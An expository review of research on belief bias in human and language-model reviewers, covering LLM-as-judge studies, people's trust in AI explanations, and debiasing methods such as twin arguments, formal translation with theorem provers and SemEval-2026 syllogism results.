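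Fang and colleagues found that ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its notes but left it out of the review. A missing criticism therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to detect the flaw, and the same is true of the human reviewers of the orthopaedic trial.

Neither study varied how believable the papers' conclusions were. The originals had all passed peer review, and the edits were meant to look plausible, so almost every conclusion was probably acceptable. The low detection rates could come from belief bias or from a general weakness at comparing claims with results. Making the same edits to papers with surprising conclusions would help distinguish these explanations.

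### When a model already has an opinion

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did vary how well a claim fits a model's beliefs. The researchers collected 27,756 arguments for different positions on subjective, harmful and false claims, and asked models to rate how persuasive they were. The models gave higher scores to bare assertions that agreed with their training than to well-made arguments against those assertions, even when the prompt told them to judge the rhetoric alone. Inflated ratings for claims the models agreed with accounted for 88% of the failures. Models showed the same problem when they graded essays and judged debates.

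This study comes closest of these to testing belief bias in model reviewers, because the conclusion's acceptability depended on the model's own beliefs and not on an answer in the prompt. However, persuasiveness is different from validity and depends partly on what the audience already thinks. A model that gives a low score to a clever defence of a false claim might be correctly predicting that most readers would reject it. The instruction to judge only the rhetoric makes this explanation less likely, but a rating of rhetoric still doesn't show whether the model would have found a flaw in the reasoning.

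Training may also have discouraged the models from praising arguments for harmful positions, regardless of whether they judge those positions true. That would be closer to motivated reasoning than to belief bias. Testing them with arguments on neutral topics, such as which of two materials conducts heat better, would avoid this problem.

### People judging what an AI says

People increasingly review the output of models, and the evidence is mixed on whether they accept any reasoning that supports the conclusion they want. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 Americans rate whether 20 news headlines or trivia statements were true. After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system classifying the statement as true or false, and they could revise their answer. Half of the participants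 also received an explanation, written by the old model GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

Deceptive explanations from an AI changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or deceptive verdicts without explanations did. Scoring higher on a test of cognitive reflection did not necessarily protect participants. But deceptive explanations were less persuasive when the AI's verdict didn't logically follow from them.

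In one example of such a gap, a false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. The AI called the headline true, explaining that the organisation had announced a bus tour for its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign. A bus tour with a different name doesn't show that the event in the headline existed.

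The quality of the link between an explanation and its verdict mattered even when people found the verdict plausible. This counts against the simplest account of belief bias, in which people don't check arguments with believable conclusions. It doesn't count against belief bias itself, because validity also made some difference to the students in the 1983 study.

This result is somewhat uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers judged the explanations' validity themselves, but they also had GPT-4 estimate how likely the public would be to think that each premise supported the verdict. A low GPT-4 score means that people are unlikely to find the explanation convincing, so it would not be surprising if they didn't. Second, the paper mislabels one of its examples. It treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but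 flight recorders are bright orange. If other trivia items had the same problem, some people who seemed to be deceived were learning a fact.

The researchers recorded participants' prior beliefs by having them rate each statement before they saw the AI's feedback, but did not vary those beliefs. A more direct test of belief bias would compare how people respond to invalid explanations when they already agree with the verdict and when they don't.

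A person who has time to investigate may still trust a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for checking its answer.

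After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research helped a little. But they were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting all its answers without doing any research.

Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. This resembles the mental models theory's account, in which people stop searching early. Finding no contradiction is also a weak reason for confidence when the subject is unfamiliar. Experts thought that, on questions the model had got wrong, only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer, so participants could follow all of them and still not find the evidence they needed.

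All the participants saw the model's answer, and most knew little about the subjects beforehand, so any belief they had in the answer came mainly from the model's reputation and its explanation. The study therefore shows deference to a source that is usually right. It measured whether people chose the right answer, not whether they could find a flaw in the model's argument. Deferring was sensible for someone who knew no Lojban, but it meant they caught none of the model's errors.

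An author label can affect how people judge a text even when the label carries no information about the subject. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One comment was that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should keep to that tradition. The comments were the same for everyone, but the label gave the author as a person, an AI, a person with AI help or an AI with human help. One group saw no label.

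| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Person | 3.35 |
| Person with AI help | 3.37 |
| No author stated | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human help | 2.59 |

Comments without a fallacy received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. So when people thought a person had written the comments, the gap in ratings between good and bad reasoning shrank from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. These people also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically. The effect came from who people thought had written the comments. The researchers had chosen fairly neutral topics to reduce the influence of people's opinions, so the study provides little evidence on whether agreeing with a comment would have the same effect.

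GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and labels saying who wrote them made little difference to the models' ratings. But not all three were better than people at telling good reasoning from bad. GPT-5.2 rated fallacious comments only 0.7 points lower than other comments, about half the gap among people who saw no label. And although author labels had little effect here, almost all the model reviewers in the physics experiments changed their verdicts on the same reasoning when told that a different answer was correct.

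## Review procedures that separate the argument from its conclusion

If reviewers judge the same reasoning differently depending on its conclusion, an obvious remedy is to keep the conclusion from influencing them. Procedures for doing this range from reading a document in a different order to having a computer program check its logic. These procedures rely on different explanations of belief bias, so evidence against one explanation is also a reason to doubt the procedures that depend on it.

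### Reading the premises first

In the 1983 recordings, people who reasoned from the premises to the conclusion were less biased than those who started with the conclusion. Reviewers might therefore do better if they read the evidence before they see the conclusion. This fits the selective scrutiny account, in which people who see a believable conclusion have little reason to examine the premises.

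*Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* (Lambell, Evans and Handley, 1999) tested the idea on 80 students at the University of Plymouth, using the 1983 materials. Each student judged eight syllogisms on a computer, with either the premises or the conclusion shown first. Half of the students saw the rest of the argument after a three-second delay, but the delay made no reliable difference to their answers. The table gives the share of conclusions the students accepted.

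| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises first | 89% | 69% | 78% | 35% |
| Conclusion first | 59% | 50% | 63% | 23% |

The students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 23 percentage points with the premises first and 11 with the conclusion first. Discrimination estimated from these pooled rates was about 0.5 with the premises first and −0.1 with the conclusion first for believable conclusions, and about 0.9 and 0.7 for unbelievable ones. So the students reasoned better when they started from the premises, and the improvement was mainly in arguments with believable conclusions.

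But the order didn't reliably change the effect of belief, which was 31 points with the premises first and 25 with the conclusion first. Students who saw the premises first also accepted more arguments of every type, including 78% of the invalid ones with believable conclusions. If reviewers behaved the same way, reading the premises first would let more of these arguments through. Belief-bias experiments usually put the premises first, and the bias is strong in them. So the result is more useful as a warning about documents that open with their findings, as most research papers do.

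A stricter version is to hide the conclusion and ask the reviewer what follows from the premises. Given that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, a careful reviewer would write that some cigarettes are not addictive. If the author's conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes, the mismatch is easy to see. Morley, Evans and Handley, in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found belief bias when people judged a given conclusion but not when they produced their own. However, Lambell and colleagues cite 1980s experiments by Jane Oakhill and her colleagues in which beliefs also affected the conclusions people produced. Hiding the conclusion is also difficult because a reviewer can often guess it from the title.

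### Instructions, training and discussion

According to the misinterpreted necessity account, people fall back on belief when the premises leave a conclusion possible but unproven. If so, explaining that a valid conclusion must follow from the premises should reduce the bias. One experiment in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* suggested that such instructions work.

Evans, Newstead and colleagues (1994), in *Debiasing by instruction*, couldn't reproduce that success. Belief bias persisted in their first experiment, although the instructions emphasised logical necessity, and again when they repeated the 1992 instructions exactly. In a third experiment, they used elaborated instructions that did not specifically mention necessity, and these did reduce the effect of belief. They concluded that instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it. It is hard to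 know what an editor should tell reviewers, because the emphasis on necessity was supposed to make the instructions work.

Short training has produced larger gains on other reasoning problems. Wim De Neys and his colleagues briefly explain to people the correct solution to a problem that has a tempting wrong answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

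Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, studied two other errors. Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is, and the conjunction fallacy means judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They concluded that training can improve people's first, intuitive answers, which would help reviewers who have little time. But *Boosting debiasing* reports that one session leaves a sizeable group still biased, and describes an attempt to improve on this by training 120 adults repeatedly.

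The title of a later paper, *No easy fix for belief bias during syllogistic reasoning?* (Boissin, Caparos and De Neys, 2023), suggests that people may be harder to train on syllogisms than on the bat-and-ball problem. Someone who understands the bat-and-ball problem can solve any version of it by the same method. Syllogisms come in many forms, and the arguments in real reports vary even more, so someone who learns why one argument is invalid may not see what is wrong with the next.

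Discussion between reviewers is another common safeguard, but it may not help them catch invalid arguments. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso ran two studies with 239 and 115 Argentinian undergraduates. Groups judged syllogisms more accurately than individuals overall, but were no better at judging invalid ones. Perhaps nobody objects when everyone in the group finds the conclusion believable.

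### A twin argument with a false conclusion

According to the mental models and selective processing accounts, people who believe a conclusion don't look for a counterexample. Reviewers can make themselves look for one by trying to write a *twin*, an argument of the same form about something else, with true premises and an obviously false conclusion. If a twin exists, the form is invalid.

Suppose a company's report contains this argument:

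> Sales staff who took our negotiation course closed more deals than staff who did not.
> Therefore, the course made them better at selling.

The reviewer first removes the subject matter, which leaves "those with X did better at Y than those without X, so X improves Y". Next, the reviewer looks for an X and a Y that make the conclusion absurd:

> Children with big feet read better than children with small feet.
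> Therefore, big feet make children better at reading.

The premise is true, because older children have bigger feet and read better. The conclusion is false, so the original argument, which has the same form, doesn't prove its conclusion either. Age explains the difference in reading, and something similar might explain the difference in sales, such as managers sending their best salespeople on the course. The reviewer can ask how many deals each group closed in the year before the course.

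If the report adds that the company chose the participants at random, the parallel argument about children's feet no longer has the same form, because foot size isn't assigned at random, and the reviewer needs a new one. Suppose ten people are randomly given red or blue pens, and those with red pens do better in a quiz. It doesn't follow that red pens improve quiz scores, because with ten people the difference could easily be luck. The reviewer should therefore ask how many salespeople took part.

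A twin, an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion, shows only that the original premises don't guarantee their conclusion. Most causal arguments in reports, including many good ones, would fail that test, so the reviewer still has to judge how likely the alternative explanation is. A twin can also mislead if the reviewer describes the argument's form too loosely. "All dogs bark, all poodles are dogs, so all poodles bark" is valid, but reducing it to "one thing is true, another thing is true, so a third thing is true" makes it easy to find a twin that seems to refute it. Failing to think of a twin doesn't show that the argument is valid.

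The evidence for this method is indirect. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, showed people pairs of syllogisms and asked which one was valid. Two such experiments found no belief bias, but three later ones did, and Trippas and colleagues infer that how an argument is presented changes how people reason about it. Comparing arguments may therefore help, but the participants didn't have to invent a twin. Most people who solve a familiar version of Wason's card puzzle don't notice that the abstract version has the same form, so a reviewer should write down which part of the twin corresponds to which part of the original.

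### Replacing the words with letters

The reviewer can also replace the argument's terms with letters and judge only its form. The argument about addictive things and cigarettes becomes "no A are B, some C are B, so some A are not C". This should prevent belief bias whatever its explanation, because the reviewer has no prior beliefs about whether the conclusion is true.

Replacing an argument's terms with letters or invented words doesn't make its logic easier to judge. Lampinen and colleagues found that people were slightly biased towards answering "valid" when syllogisms used invented words, and two of the older models they tested were strongly biased that way. A reviewer who judges such versions may therefore be unaffected by the content and still accept many invalid arguments. Using letters is more useful if a computer program makes the final judgement.

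Several systems entered in SemEval-2026 Task 11, the competition that combined accuracy and content effect in one score, work this way. In two of the competition's four parts, systems had to judge syllogisms, in English for one part and in 12 languages for the other. The remaining two parts repeated these tasks with irrelevant premises mixed in, and systems also had to identify the relevant ones. The organisers provided the 960 English syllogisms described earlier for training and ranked the English entries on 191 others.

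In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument as three standard sentences, such as "All B are A". An ordinary program then identified the form of each sentence and the positions of the letters, and looked up the combination in a list. Of the 256 possible combinations, 24 are valid if every category has at least one member. For arguments in other languages, Gemini first translated words such as "all" and "some" into English but left the subject terms untranslated.

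A language model can also learn the valid forms directly. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on thousands of artificial syllogisms covering all 256 combinations, some with real nouns and others with symbols or gibberish. Their systems got perfect scores on three of the four parts, but only 89% accuracy on the fourth, which combined many languages with irrelevant premises. On the basic English part, the model got everything right without a special penalty for bias. These results are impressive for syllogisms, but no comparable list of forms exists for the arguments in a typical report.

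### Formal logic and theorem provers

An *automated theorem prover* is a program that searches for a proof of a conclusion from given premises. It can handle more complicated arguments than a table of syllogisms, but someone has to translate the argument into formal logic first. For example, "All roses are flowers" becomes the symbolic form of "for every x, if x is a rose, then x is a flower".

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* used Qwen3 4B, a small model, to translate one sentence at a time. Fixed rules then converted the result for the prover, Prover9, which determined whether the conclusion followed. The table compares the system with two alternatives on 500 training examples. The content effect in the table is in percentage points and, unlike the content-effect score, also includes any difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments.

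| Who judges validity | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, from the original sentences | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, from the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Prover9, from the formulas | 95.8% | 2.3 |

Translating the argument helped only when the prover judged the result. The formulas still contained words such as "computer" as category names, so the model's knowledge of those categories could influence its judgment. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained small models to judge formulas themselves and found a similar problem. One of their models was right 90% of the time with ordinary sentences but 61% with formulas alone, and its content effect rose from 10 points to 31. Their best models mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments.

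### How much the competition scores mean

The table gives official or reported results on the English part of the competition.

| System | Accuracy | Content effect | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues, letters and a list of valid forms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Shaikh and colleagues, trained model | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash by itself | 98.4% | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| UFAL-CUNI, translation and Prover9 | 95.3% | 3.2 | 39.1 |
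| Abi Akl and colleagues, sentences and formulas | 90.6% | 8.6 | 27.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy implies only three mistakes, although its ranking score is less than half that of the two leading systems. With about 48 arguments of each type, a single mistake lowers accuracy to 99.5% and produces a content effect of about 1 point, which together reduce the ranking score from 100 to 58.

The UFAL-CUNI researchers also showed that a system with no bias at all will usually appear to have some. Its mistakes will rarely be spread exactly evenly over the four types of argument, and the measure counts every difference as a content effect, whichever direction it goes in. They estimate the average result for an unbiased system as follows, where *a* is its accuracy and *N* is the number of arguments of each type:

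> expected content effect ≈ 200 × √( a(1 − a) / (πN) )

With 98% accuracy and 48 arguments of each type, this gives 2.3 points and a ranking score of about 45. When the researchers simulated unbiased systems, they found that only four competition entries had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. The results are therefore good evidence that these systems can judge short syllogisms accurately, but the ranking is weak evidence of which accurate systems are less biased.

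By the same formula, an unbiased system with 95.8% accuracy on 500 arguments would show an average content effect of about 2.0 points by chance, so Prover9's 2.3 points are no evidence of bias. When Qwen3 4B judges the sentences itself, chance would produce about 3.7 points, far below the observed 14.7.

### When the translator repairs the argument

A prover checks only the formulas it receives. Suppose a translator is given the argument "All flowers have petals, and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers." The first premise should become "if x is a flower, then x has petals". If the translator instead writes "if x has petals, then x is a flower", the prover will correctly report that the conclusion follows from the formulas, even though the original argument is invalid. Revlin and his collaborators thought this same misreading caused many human errors.

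A translator who believes the conclusion may make such changes without noticing, because the repaired argument looks like what the author must have meant. The bias then affects the translation instead of the verdict, and it is harder to see because the verdict comes with a proof. The translator has many more opportunities to make such changes when the argument is informal. To formalise the argument about the negotiation course, someone has to supply a premise such as "the two groups of staff were otherwise alike". That premise makes the argument look much stronger, but the reviewer should be asking whether it is true.

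Muhamad and colleagues report that a version of their system sometimes made this kind of error, turning an invalid argument into a valid form by including an irrelevant premise. The example in their paper also doesn't match its translation. The original argument is that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline, so all cats are animals. In the translation, all felines are animals and all cats are animals, so all cats are felines. The translation changes a "some" to an "all", turns the conclusion into a premise and adds a new conclusion. Both versions are invalid, so the system would still give the right verdict, even though it had checked a different argument.

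Sometimes the wording allows more than one translation. In one SemEval argument, the premises were that "it is not true that any flower is a plant" and that all roses are flowers, and the conclusion was that some roses are not plants. The UFAL-CUNI researchers read the first premise as "not every flower is a plant", so the conclusion does not follow. In the traditional logic that the organisers used, the first premise means "no flower is a plant", and the conclusion follows.

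None of this shows that translation errors favour believable conclusions. The prover's small content effect suggests that they didn't on short syllogisms, where the translator has little to add. The UFAL-CUNI researchers translated one sentence at a time to reduce bias, but this made no difference compared with translating the whole argument at once. It might matter more for a long report. Someone who hasn't seen the original could also turn the formulas back into ordinary sentences, which the reviewer could compare with the author's words. The translator should mark any premise they added, so that the reviewer can judge whether it is true.

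### Recording a verdict before seeing the answer

When there is an official answer, the reviewer can judge the reasoning before seeing that answer. The reviewer first writes down whether each important step holds and, if one doesn't, what is wrong with it. This is meant to keep the reviewer from deferring to the official answer.

The procedure works only if the first verdict stays on record. In the physics experiments, models that saw the correct answer after giving a first verdict withdrew some of their correct objections along with the mistaken ones. Seeing the answer also helped models catch solutions with wrong answers, so an editor should keep both verdicts and ask for a reason whenever they differ. A reviewer who withdraws an objection should have to explain why the step is sound without relying on the fact that the answer is right.

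Separating the argument from its conclusion doesn't help when the reviewer already knows or can guess the conclusion. An expert reading a proof of a familiar theorem starts with a belief about the conclusion, regardless of which document comes first.

### Testing reviewers with planted arguments

An organisation can measure its reviewers' bias by mixing arguments of known validity into their ordinary work. Invalid arguments with believable conclusions are the most important, but a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all of them. The test also needs valid arguments and invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions, so that the organisation can calculate accuracy and the content-effect score.

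One existing test of belief bias uses eight pairs of syllogisms. In each pair, logic and belief agree on one item and conflict on the other. Suitable items from real work are harder to find. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban that experts either confirmed or marked for errors. But the errors lead to wrong final answers, so these solutions can't show whether reviewers miss a flaw when the answer is right. A better method would be to take a correct solution, introduce an error into a step that the answer depends on and leave the answer unchanged.

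Someone then has to check the items carefully. The UFAL-CUNI researchers found that 10 of their system's 21 errors on the 500 training examples came from wrong labels. In one case, the premises were that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals. The conclusion that no birds can fly follows from these premises but was labelled invalid, so a reviewer who judged the argument correctly would have been marked wrong.

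Small tests also give imprecise results. If a reviewer passes 6 of 20 planted invalid arguments, the estimated rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. That is too wide to rank individual reviewers, although an organisation could combine results from many reviewers to compare two procedures. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted arguments, especially if these look neater than ordinary work.

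### What the procedures cost

The procedures differ greatly in how much work they require and in where researchers have tested them.

| Procedure | Main cost | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| Premises before conclusion | Rearranging the document | Syllogisms and "if–then" arguments |
| Stronger instructions | Writing them once | Syllogisms only |
| Short training | At least one session per reviewer | Mostly other reasoning puzzles |
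| Group discussion | Several people's time for each argument | Syllogisms and other reasoning problems |
| Twin argument | Several minutes for each inference | Only a related task with syllogisms |
| Letters and a list of valid forms | A model to rewrite each argument | Syllogisms only |
| Translation and a prover | A model, a prover and someone to check the formulas | Syllogisms only, as a remedy for belief bias |
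| Verdict before answer | A second stage of review | Physics solutions, with model reviewers |
| Planted arguments | Experts to write and check items | Syllogisms, and other work with wrong answers |

Reordering a document or changing the instructions takes almost no effort per argument, but the evidence suggests that neither removes the bias. Formal translation has the best results on syllogisms, and a small model can do most of it. It takes much more time when a person has to check the formulas, as Abi Akl and colleagues did for all 191 arguments in the English test. Checking every inference in a long report that way would often take longer than reviewing the report itself.

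Writing a twin needs no software, but writing one for every step would be slow. A reviewer can instead write one only for the inference that matters most to the decision. In the report on the negotiation course, that is the step from better sales to the claim that the course caused them, because the company will rely on it to decide whether to pay for the course again.
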